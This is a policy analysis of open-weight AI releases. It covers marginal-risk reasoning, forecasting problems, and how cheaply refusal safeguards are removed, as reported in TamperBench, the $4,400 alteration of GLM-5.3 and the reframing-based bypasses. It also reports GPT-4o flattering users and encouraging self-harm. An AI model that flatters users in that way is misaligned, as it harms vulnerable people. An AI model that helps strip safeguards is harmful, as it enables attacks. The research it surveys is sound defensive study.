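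Open weights spread that control less widely than advocates suggest. Most organisations can adapt a model but cannot afford to train a comparable one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Llama 2, a small effort by current standards, would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Users therefore depend on a few developers to keep publishing. Open models also don't weaken the companies that supply the chips. Huang himself says, "Free AI should be great for chips." Nathalie Klauser, a specialist in digital ethics who wants international regulation, told Swissinfo that this imbalance of power worries her more than whether models are open or closed.

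Huang's position has strong political backing. Nvidia's board announced on 23 November that it would reinstate him after a resignation. President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened on his behalf, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

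For most customers, the more immediate benefit is price. The bank Revolut told Cybernews that it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. The figure is Revolut's own and does not account for any change in code quality. Gilbert expects choice to keep pushing costs down, but warns that the best open model does not guarantee the best agent. Businesses still have to pay for the security of the whole system, including the maintainers who repair it.

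### Marginal risk, step by step

None of these benefits would justify a release that caused a disaster, so supporters also argue about how to measure the danger. Many use the marginal risk framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in February 2024, which compares the risks of open models with those of closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

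The framework's creators explained to a reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that "marginal" does not mean small here. The analysis has six steps, illustrated here with spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to each victim.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attackers, their resources and their method. Kapoor and colleagues look at a 2023 paper by Hazell, whose attacker has little skill, plans the campaign and leaves the writing to a language model.
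2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals sent such emails long before language models. The analyst needs to know how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Hazell gives examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the overall harm.
3. Examine existing defences. Email services filter messages, and operating systems block some malicious attachments. Many of these defences work equally well against a human's email and a model's.
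4. Look for evidence of added risk. The analyst asks whether an open model gets more messages past those defences, or deceives more of the people who read them, than the attacker's other tools would. Kapoor and colleagues found no such comparison in Hazell's paper.
5. Consider how easily defenders can respond. They might improve the filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. If writing the emails was already cheap, for example, a cheaper way to write them may change little.

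To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose that filters stop 95% of messages and that recipients fall victim to 2% of the rest.

| What attackers can use | Messages sent | Messages delivered | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Closed models only | 25,000 | 1,250 | 25 |
| Closed and open models | 30,000 | 1,500 | 30 |

If attackers could already misuse closed models, the open model adds five victims, while AI as a whole has added 20. If defenders then improve the filters to stop 98.5% of messages, 450 of the 30,000 arrive and the number of victims falls to nine, below the level before AI. An attacker who adapts to the new filters would push the number of victims up again.

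Real estimates are much harder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a phishing scenario and calculates how much risk AI adds when all the attackers use it fully, compared with a baseline of no significant AI use. That result corresponds to the 20 additional victims in the example. Someone deciding whether to release one more open model would also need the smaller figure.

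Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, had a complete analysis. The other six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not prove them wrong. In its own analysis, Kapoor's team found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to a particular victim and run them on a phone.

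They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this, and in their demonstration ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a piece of code. The rating was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are much weaker now that GLM-5.3 is public. Anyone who cites the 2024 rating in favour of a new release would have to repeat the analysis first.

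The framework also does not cover how a developer should weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When each release raises the baseline

In the example, a government might allow any release that adds no more than five victims. The open model passes, and the total reaches 30. If six later models each add five more, the total doubles to 60 without anyone breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern about AI developers generally and notes that they use baselines inconsistently.

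The usual reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little once a rival's equally capable model is public. Closed developers have reasoned this way too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, considered risk relative to competitors' models. Several allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a similar model with weaker safeguards appeared.

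Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable but doubt that the total risk would stay the same. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and an attacker may combine two models with different strengths. They also doubt that a company can judge a competitor's model accurately. This is easier when the competitor's weights are public, since anyone can test them. The reply is also weaker when the new model is somewhat better than the old one, which is usually why a developer releases it.

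Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show how the harm adds up across releases. In the phishing example, officials would see 50 additional victims after the seventh open release, instead of the five shown by the release-by-release comparison. But the fixed-baseline figure doesn't show whether blocking the next model would help much, so officials need both. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that asking only about the next model discourages the cooperation that could limit the total. If every developer points to what the others have done, none has a reason to stop. An agreement among developers could prevent later releases from adding to the total, but it wouldn't remove the models people have already downloaded.

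## The case for preparing the web because release is likely and its effects are hard to foresee

No such agreement exists, and some researchers doubt that one will come in time. They expect developers in several countries to keep publishing capable weights, whatever any single company or government decides. They also doubt that anyone can predict the effects of a release in detail. So they want developers to make releases safer, and everyone else to build a web that can withstand attacks nobody has foreseen.

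### Wonderful, terrible and inevitable

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, summed up this view in the subtitle of his 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". He calls the models wonderful because they spread power and let outsiders do safety research, and he thinks any good future with AI may depend on both. His main example of their harm is fake sexual images of real people, including children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child abuse, found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the results.

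Casper supported his claim of inevitability by citing the pace of releases. He said that since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a new leading open-weight model had appeared every few weeks, only months behind the leading closed models. That pattern has continued, but it doesn't prove that developers will publish every later model.

A better argument for expecting releases is that many developers have different reasons to make them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, lists several. Some developers believe in open science or expect outsiders to find faults that internal tests miss. Others give a model away to increase demand for something else they sell. The French company Mistral presents its releases as a route to national independence in AI. Customers also want open-weight models. In a survey by the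 consultancy Capgemini, cited by Cybernews, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of them over the next year.

Suppose eight developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 30% chance of publishing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight hold back is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one release is about 94%. With only two such developers it is 51%, and if all eight follow the same government's instructions it is 30%. Release is close to inevitable only if many developers can build the model and no one can influence them all.

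The second condition is in some doubt, because Beijing has power over the Chinese companies that lead in open weights. In October 2026 it announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis by the American security think tank CNAS. Mistral, Nvidia and Amazon would still be free to publish open weights even under a strict Chinese rule.

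Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise China will supply the models that the rest of the world builds on. A writer in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread the knowledge worldwide. That argument is about national leadership, and the extra time might still help people who repair software.

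Astral Codex Ten instead predicts that governments will do little until criminals use an open model for a seriously damaging attack, and will then panic and ban open weights. It therefore advises safety advocates not to use their political influence to push for a ban now. If this prediction is right, releases are likely only until the first such attack. But a ban would leave existing copies in circulation, so the web would still need to cope with them.

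### Why the effects are hard to predict

Forecasting the harm from a release requires knowing how many people run the model, what they use it for and how often that causes damage. The provider of a closed model can estimate all this from its own records. For downloaded weights, the nearest substitute is the download count, which is only a rough guide to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month. Even a complete list of attacks would not give a rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many harmless uses there are.

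Z.ai accepts much of this. With Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, it wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide for developers of the most capable open models. The guide concedes that after release a developer can neither watch for misuse nor trace an incident to its source. Z.ai has a commercial interest in showing that open releases are manageable, so this admission is more credible than it would be from a competitor.

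People also make altered versions of released models, which makes the effects of a release harder to forecast. Casper found about 7,000 on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated", labels for models whose safeguards have been removed. The search misses variants with other names and includes some that hardly anyone uses. A forecaster would need to know what each variant can do and how widely it is used. Testing thousands of them takes a lot of computing, especially if the testers also try to tamper with each one. Casper and colleagues say that hosting sites struggle even to find the models that break their own content rules. Some researchers can work out from the weights which model a variant was made from, but knowing its origin isn't enough to predict how it behaves.

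Variants can also go wrong by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without its new owner noticing. They also share the worry about monoculture. A thousand products that inherited the same flaw from one base model could all fail on the same day, whereas products with unrelated flaws would tend to fail one at a time. The average number of failures might be the same, but simultaneous failures are much more dangerous. To predict which pattern will occur, a forecaster would have to know which flaws survive retraining in which variants.

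Agent software also makes the effects of release harder to foresee, because it can make a model more capable after release without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for ability that the advertised test results do not show. A little extra training, or software that makes the model reason in repeated rounds, can bring out this ability. Tools can also supply missing knowledge. In one experiment they describe, researchers kept material on biological threats out of a model's training data, but the model could still answer questions on the subject when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

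For this reason Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to record the tools, memory and other software they used in each test. Their 2026 Singapore Consensus lists research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. Better records would make tests easier to compare, but to predict a model's future ability, testers would have to connect it to agent software that nobody has written yet.

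Agents belonging to strangers also react to one another. Suppose two people each tell an agent to sell used laptops for 1% less than the cheapest competitor. Each instruction is sensible on its own, but the agents keep undercutting each other, and after 100 cuts the price has fallen by 63%. A forecaster would need to know how often such agents meet and how each responds. With 10,000 different agents there are almost 50 million possible pairs, and most operators do not publish their instructions. Bengio and colleagues say researchers are still studying how to manage the risks of many interacting agents.

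Agents that run on closed models can start the same price war. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights worsen systemic risks, which affect a whole system such as a market, so they left those risks out of their guide. This is a reasonable way to limit speculation, though the lack of records would make such evidence hard to find.

Finally, a forecaster would need to know how long a fault stays in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI brought back the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that it could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss models. To estimate the remaining harm from a faulty open model, a forecaster would have to know what share of users still run it after a month or a year. A hosting company can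 count the copies on its own servers, but not those on private machines.

### One test and ten thousand systems

An invented example shows how these problems multiply. A careful developer is about to publish a model. Its testers examine the original and a version they have retrained to obey harmful requests. They test each version with three sets of tools in two agent programs, for a total of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 systems. After release, users make 50 variants and combine them with 20 sets of tools and 10 agent programs. Later, the numbers of variants, tool sets and agent programs each grow by a fifth.

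| | Variants | Tool sets | Agent programs | Possible systems | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 100% |
| Some months later | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.12% |
| After further growth | 60 | 24 | 12 | 17,280 | 0.07% |

If a full test of each system takes one server a day, testing all 10,000 would take that server about 27 years. There are even more systems to test if operators combine models. If an agent uses one variant to plan and another to carry out the plan, the 50 variants allow 2,500 pairings (including each variant paired with itself), which gives 500,000 systems.

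These percentages overstate how little the developer knows, because many of the systems would behave alike and a few would handle most tasks. If the 12 tested systems handle 70% of all tasks, the developer learns a good deal about ordinary use from testing them. The developer learns less about attacks, because an attacker can search the other 9,988 systems for the one that works best.

The developer can also look for the worst case instead of trying every combination. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI retrained the model for malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. If the strongest known form of tampering and the best tools do not make a model dangerous, weaker combinations probably won't either. But this conclusion holds only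 until someone invents a stronger method. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Safer releases and a sturdier web

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which the evidence of a model's safety determines how widely its developer may share it. Specialists would define dangerous uses, such as help with a chemical weapon, and testers would check the model for them. Most models could remain open to everyone. Only verified researchers could download a riskier model with clear scientific value, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and write that a model that cannot be released safely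 "must not be released at all."

The weakest part of this plan is the tier for verified researchers. One careless or dishonest researcher can turn a restricted release into an open one, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. Medical databases can also leak this way, but a leaked model can be used to write malicious code.

The plan would also need several developers to follow the same standard. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and added safeguards. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on a general index of ability, was free to download. They concede that the index did not measure the dangers Anthropic had tested for. Still, without a common standard, one company may withhold a model while another publishes one just as capable.

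Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open weights than for closed models, because no provider can block misuse of open weights. They assess how prepared society is as well as what a model can do. On that reasoning, a model too dangerous for today's web might become acceptable once enough people have repaired their software. But anyone can download the weights, so a developer would have to consider poorly protected countries as well as its own.

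Preparation works against many systems at once. Repairing a software flaw blocks attacks that rely on it, whichever model variant found it. Bengio and colleagues recommend faster software repairs, shared reports of serious incidents, and worldwide checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a virus with a model's help. They made resilience a separate priority this year because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Özcan and colleagues also recommend joint exercises in which security agencies practise responding to misuse of open models.

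Rival states have a reason to cooperate on this work. Once weights are public, misuse can start in one country and cause damage in another, so Bengio and colleagues call managing it "a shared international interest". They compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus include people from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that at least their researchers can agree. But the Consensus is a research agenda and doesn't bind any government or company. Cooperation may also be harder on hacking than on biological weapons, because many governments use software flaws for spying.

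### Does "inevitable" excuse the developers?

Critics of this view can point out that a fairly small number of organisations still decide whether to release models. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more tests, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls American open releases voluntary and one-off, and proposes exempting AI companies from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable weights on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent safety tests. If a government can make that bargain, it can presumably also bargain for fewer releases.

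Believing that release is inevitable can also make it happen. If eight developers all publish their weights because each expects the other seven to, their belief has caused a release they could have avoided. Artzi has a similar worry about the whole debate. He thinks that people in it are pursuing their own interests and so giving up any chance of steering how AI develops.

Casper's proposals partly answer this objection, because most of them concern what developers should do before they publish. Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, let testers tamper with the weights, and release a model in stages, for example by keeping some of its layers on their own servers at first so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. Preparation is also worthwhile when release is only likely. In the earlier example, two developers were enough for a 51% chance of release within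 a year, and most software takes longer than that to secure. None of this excuses a developer who skips the tests on the grounds that somebody else would have published anyway.

### Preparation as a pretext for gatekeeping

Many supporters of open weights worry instead that "preparing the web" will become a reason to make people prove who they are. Under the tiered approach, someone must decide who counts as a verified researcher, and a student or an independent programmer may not qualify. Bengio and colleagues also want ways to identify agents so that investigators can trace the agents' actions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that government restriction is a greater risk than open models themselves. It warns that top-down control could interfere with people's access to information and services.

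A recent case lends this worry some support. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order concerned closed models, and people running open models on their own machines could keep working.

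Advocates can reply that most preparation requires no such checks. A browser company can repair a flaw without knowing who its users are, and a hospital can keep backups without asking what model an attacker might use. DNA companies would have to check their customers, but nobody would need permission to run a model. Özcan and colleagues would also leave most models fully open. The objection is stronger against verified downloads and against identity rules for agents, where the loss of privacy depends on the design. Those measures need a separate justification, since a government could pay for all the software repairs without adopting either.

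## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

The developer of a closed model can protect it in six main ways. Most of them depend on the developer running the model, so they stop working when someone else runs it.

| Safeguard | Closed model, used through its provider | Open weights rented from a hosting company | Open weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains, and the provider controls any retraining | Remains, unless the host offers an altered version | Remains at first, but the user can remove it |
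| Filters on requests and replies | Provider runs them | Host may run its own | User may install them and can switch them off |
| Usage monitoring | Provider can search its records | Host can search its records | Only the user has any records |
| Account bans | Provider can close the account | Host can close it, but the user can go to another host | No account exists |
| Later corrections | Reach everyone at once | Reach users when the host installs them | Reach only users who download them |
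| Recall | Provider can withdraw the model | Host can stop offering it, but other copies remain | Impossible |

Refusal training is the only safeguard built into the weights. Developers can publish filters alongside a model, and Casper and colleagues consider this very valuable because a hospital or a bank, for example, may want to use them. But anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filters.

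Even careful refusal training does not limit what people can do on the web, because they can alter the weights or download another developer's model that refuses less. A better training method might make weights harder to alter, but it would not affect models from developers who don't use it.

### Why trained refusals are easy to undo

Refusal training changes how a model tends to use its knowledge but leaves most of it in place. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training, and learns to refuse requests in a much shorter phase afterwards.

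Suppose a model would answer 95% of harmful requests after pretraining, and refusal training lowers this to 5%. The knowledge needed to produce those answers is still in the weights. The developer cannot easily remove it, because the model uses much of the same knowledge to answer harmless questions and needs some grasp of a subject to recognise a dangerous request. A user can push the figure back towards 95% by training the model further, with the same kind of calculation the developer used to lower it.

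Whoever holds a closed model's weights can reverse its refusals just as easily. OpenAI, for example, had reduced the refusals of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Some providers also let customers retrain a closed model through the provider's service, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way. But the provider can inspect the training material and refuse the customer.

If one user alters a model so that it no longer refuses requests and uploads the result, other people can download it without knowing how to make the change themselves.

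### A test of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily models lose their refusals. The team, led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the AI security non-profit FAR.AI, tampered with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about eight billion weights. Some were base models, which have been through pretraining only. Other researchers had trained five of the models, all variants of one Llama 3 model, to resist tampering.

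The team tampered with the models in nine ways. Two used only harmless training material, to imitate a business that adapts a model to its own work and accidentally weakens its refusals. The other seven were deliberate attacks. For each pairing of a model and an attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The team also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and discarded any setting that lowered its original score by more than a tenth, because an attack that removes refusals can also badly damage the model. Without this rule, one attack on a Qwen model with eight billion weights produced high harm scores but cut its result on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model in that state agrees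 to nearly anything but is probably little help to a criminal.

Even with the rule in place, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack averaged 0.84 across the models, but straightforward retraining on harmful material was nearly as effective, averaging 0.81 to 0.82. Harmless retraining also raised the scores, though much less. On one Llama 3 model, the score averaged 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after the deliberate attacks.

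The developers' own safety training made little difference to how harmful the models were after an attack. Qwen models that had received further training from their developer were somewhat less harmful than the base versions. With four billion weights, the further-trained model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama family, the further-trained models were more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

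In a shorter trial, larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. One form of retraining brought Llama 3 to 0.83 with eight billion weights and 0.93 with 70 billion. Qwen3 reached 0.81 with eight billion and 0.86 with 32 billion.

These scores measure how willing a model is to answer and how convincing it sounds, not whether its instructions would work. A model of this size could not carry out the kind of hacking that makes GLM-5.3 worrying. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the sample as 21 of the most popular open-weight models, which is an overstatement because the sample includes five experimental variants of the same Llama. In the same press release, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says the weaknesses may not be unique to open models and calls open weights essential to AI research and accountability.

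### What it cost to alter GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 can do serious damage, since it builds working exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, depending on the situation.

GLM-5.3 refused when the researchers asked it directly for malicious help. When they presented the request differently, it took part 64% of the time, according to Kumari. A technique that interfered with the model's reasoning raised this to 92%. Neither technique changed the weights. The rate reached 100% only in a copy whose weights the researchers had altered. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade report on the tests, warns that this result does not mean GLM-5.3's safeguards always fail.

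Making the altered copy took about 2,200 hours of processing on graphics chips and cost about $4,400, at $2 an hour. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2 cost more than 1,300 times as much.

The researchers then measured refusals on three standard collections of harmful requests. The altered copy refused about 3% and 2% of the requests in two collections, where the original model had refused over 90%, and 12% in the third. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a single figure of 6%, which matches the average of the three. The altered copy did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability, and its scores on some hacking tests fell by only a few per cent.

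Most users would not have to spend the $4,400, because several other developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

Tom's Hardware plays down these findings, noting that altered models are common on Hugging Face, often for use in simulated attacks, and that Anthropic has a commercial interest. That interest is a weaker reason for doubt because the Waterloo team found much the same in models from three other developers. A better objection is that few people could run a model as large as GLM-5.3 at home, though criminals with money can rent servers. There is also a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which refused only 14% of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it.

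Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks did not succeed against "safeguarded Claude models". This does not show that Anthropic trains refusals better than Z.ai does, because a hosted model can have filters around it as well as refusals in its weights. An outsider also could not repeat the $4,400 alteration on Claude, whose weights are private. The difference between filters and trained refusals hardly matters to an ordinary user, because Claude comes with its filters and a downloaded GLM-5.3 does not, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to release a model like Claude as open weights and keep it safe.

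### Models that refuse less to begin with

Someone who wants help with an attack can avoid the work of removing safeguards by choosing a more permissive model. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking tasks, along with biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. The unaltered model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

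The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reached a slightly milder conclusion about the same model. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help an agent develop exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it tested, which implies that they block some. The two organisations probably defined dangerous questions differently. The Center also thought GLM-5.2 might be better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting manipulation, both by users and by hidden instructions aimed at an agent. But it had tested this only with text, and it added that people who run the model themselves can bypass the safeguards anyway.

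Some models were permissive long before GLM-5.2. In the Waterloo study, Mistral's seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had a harm score of 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

Models that refuse fewer requests also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in it suffered. Training a model to refuse more attackers will probably make it refuse more of the people investigating attacks, because both send it the same sort of code.

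Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to refuse more than its predecessor. Tom's Hardware reports that, as released, it refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. SaferAI and Anthropic used different tests, so the size of the improvement can't be calculated from their figures. If the improvement is real, it closed off the easiest route for casual users, which was simply to ask the model, but altering the weights is as cheap as before.

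If five developers publish equally capable models and four make their safeguards permanent, an attacker will download the fifth. The safeguards on the other four matter only when those models can do something dangerous that the fifth cannot. A lasting safeguard is therefore most useful on the strongest open model and of little use on a model weaker than an unprotected rival.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

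If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. Before pretraining, the developer filters out documents about, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then gets much less dangerous knowledge from it. To restore that knowledge, the attacker has to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more computing power and some idea of what to look for.

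In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering for biology. They trained models from scratch on filtered text and then tried to teach them the missing subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected only after pretraining. Casper and colleagues, in a review that O'Brien co-wrote, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

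The filter also discarded many harmless documents, which is hard to avoid. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would remove 99,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

| | Dangerous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
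| Discarded | 99,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 989,901,000 |

About 99% of the documents the filter removes are harmless. The developer loses only 1% of the collection, but the losses will be mostly in subjects close to the dangerous one, such as vaccine research. A looser filter would keep some of those documents but also let more dangerous ones through.

Nobody knows yet how many dangerous documents a filter can safely miss. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The 1,000 documents left in the example might be too few to make a small model dangerous but enough for a large one. A model may also piece together a dangerous conclusion from facts that are harmless separately, and no filter that judges one document at a time would catch that. Filtering is harder still because the text is in many languages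 and because the same paragraph can be dangerous in one context and routine in another. If the filter fails, the developer may find out only at the end of an expensive training run and have to start again.

Results since the biology experiment have been mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not given lasting protection when researchers tried to remove a narrow scientific topic, perhaps because a model can work out what is missing from the surrounding field. It has also failed to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, probably because these take far fewer examples to teach than a science does.

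Wallace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found that a version of filtering made little difference to gpt-oss. This result is hard to compare with the successful experiments because developers often do not say how much text they removed or how much computing they used for the filter. Casper and colleagues think that whether filtering works may depend on the details of the method.

Filtering also protects less when a model runs in an agent with a browser, because the agent can look up some of what the developer left out. The agent still has to find the right sources, and a model without training in the field may misunderstand them.

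### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from what most customers want. Writing invoices or repairing websites doesn't require knowing how a virus becomes more contagious. Removing that material makes the model less useful to some medical researchers, but most people wouldn't notice.

Hacking uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Writing a safe program requires knowing what happens when it receives more data than it has room for, and an attacker can use the same fact to take control of the machine. Public notes for a software fix often explain the flaw too. Filtering all this out of the training data would leave a model that writes insecure code and cannot help fix it. The developer would also be giving up a large part of the product, since programming is one of the main things people pay for.

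An agent can also make up for gaps in its knowledge more easily in hacking than in biology. It can run an attempted exploit on a test machine, read the error message and try again hundreds of times in a night. Testing whether biological instructions work usually takes a laboratory, materials and weeks of waiting.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A developer might leave collections of finished exploits out of the training data. That could slow down a weak model, but a strong one could probably still learn to write exploits from the remaining material on software. Filtering, the lasting safeguard with the best evidence behind it, therefore offers the least protection against the danger people most often raise about GLM-5.3.

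### Training against tampering

Other researchers accept that the model will learn dangerous things and try to make its safeguards harder to remove. In one common design, the developer tampers with a copy of the model and measures how much harmful behaviour returns. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same tampering would bring back less, and repeats this many times. Other methods disrupt the internal calculations that lead to harmful answers. Unlike filtering, these methods do not need a clean division between dangerous and useful text, so in principle they could apply to hacking.

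Many inventors of such methods report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one round of small changes to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best withstand only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One reason for the difference is that inventors choose which attacks to test and how to measure success. A method can do well against the attack its inventor had in mind and fail against a slightly different one.

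Hossain and colleagues tested the methods against the same set of attacks. (Two of them, Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine, also worked on the review that found the gap, so the two sources are not fully independent.) The best of the five published variants of Llama 3, TAR, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12. But even before an attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few customers would accept that loss for partial protection.

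The team also applied seven protection methods to three models, using the settings each method's inventors recommended. On two of the models, four of the methods changed the average harm score under deliberate attack by no more than 0.04. Two more nearly wiped out the Llama models' knowledge, cutting their test scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but the harm scores still averaged at least 0.70. The seventh, a fresh version of TAR, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

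The methods did better against weaker tampering. The team tried a short round of retraining in which only 2% of the material was harmful. After some tuning, a method called Booster reduced one Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model still scored 0.41. This could help a business that retrains a model on its own records and does not notice a few bad examples among them. It would not stop an attacker, who can train for longer on worse material. Under full-strength attack, the tuned models still scored 0.82 or more.

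Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering too expensive to be worthwhile. A safeguard that costs $500,000 to break would deter most criminals, though not a government. But it achieves nothing if an equally capable unprotected model is free. Because one successful attacker can share the altered weights with everyone, the safeguard has to deter even the richest person willing to publish them.

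### Testing the worst altered version

A developer who cannot prevent tampering can still test, before release, what a tampered model could do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing for biology and let it work as an agent in a programming environment for hacking.

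The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "high" level of danger in both areas. The researchers also compared it with other open-weight models and found that it might add slightly to what those could do in biology, without substantially advancing the most dangerous abilities available.

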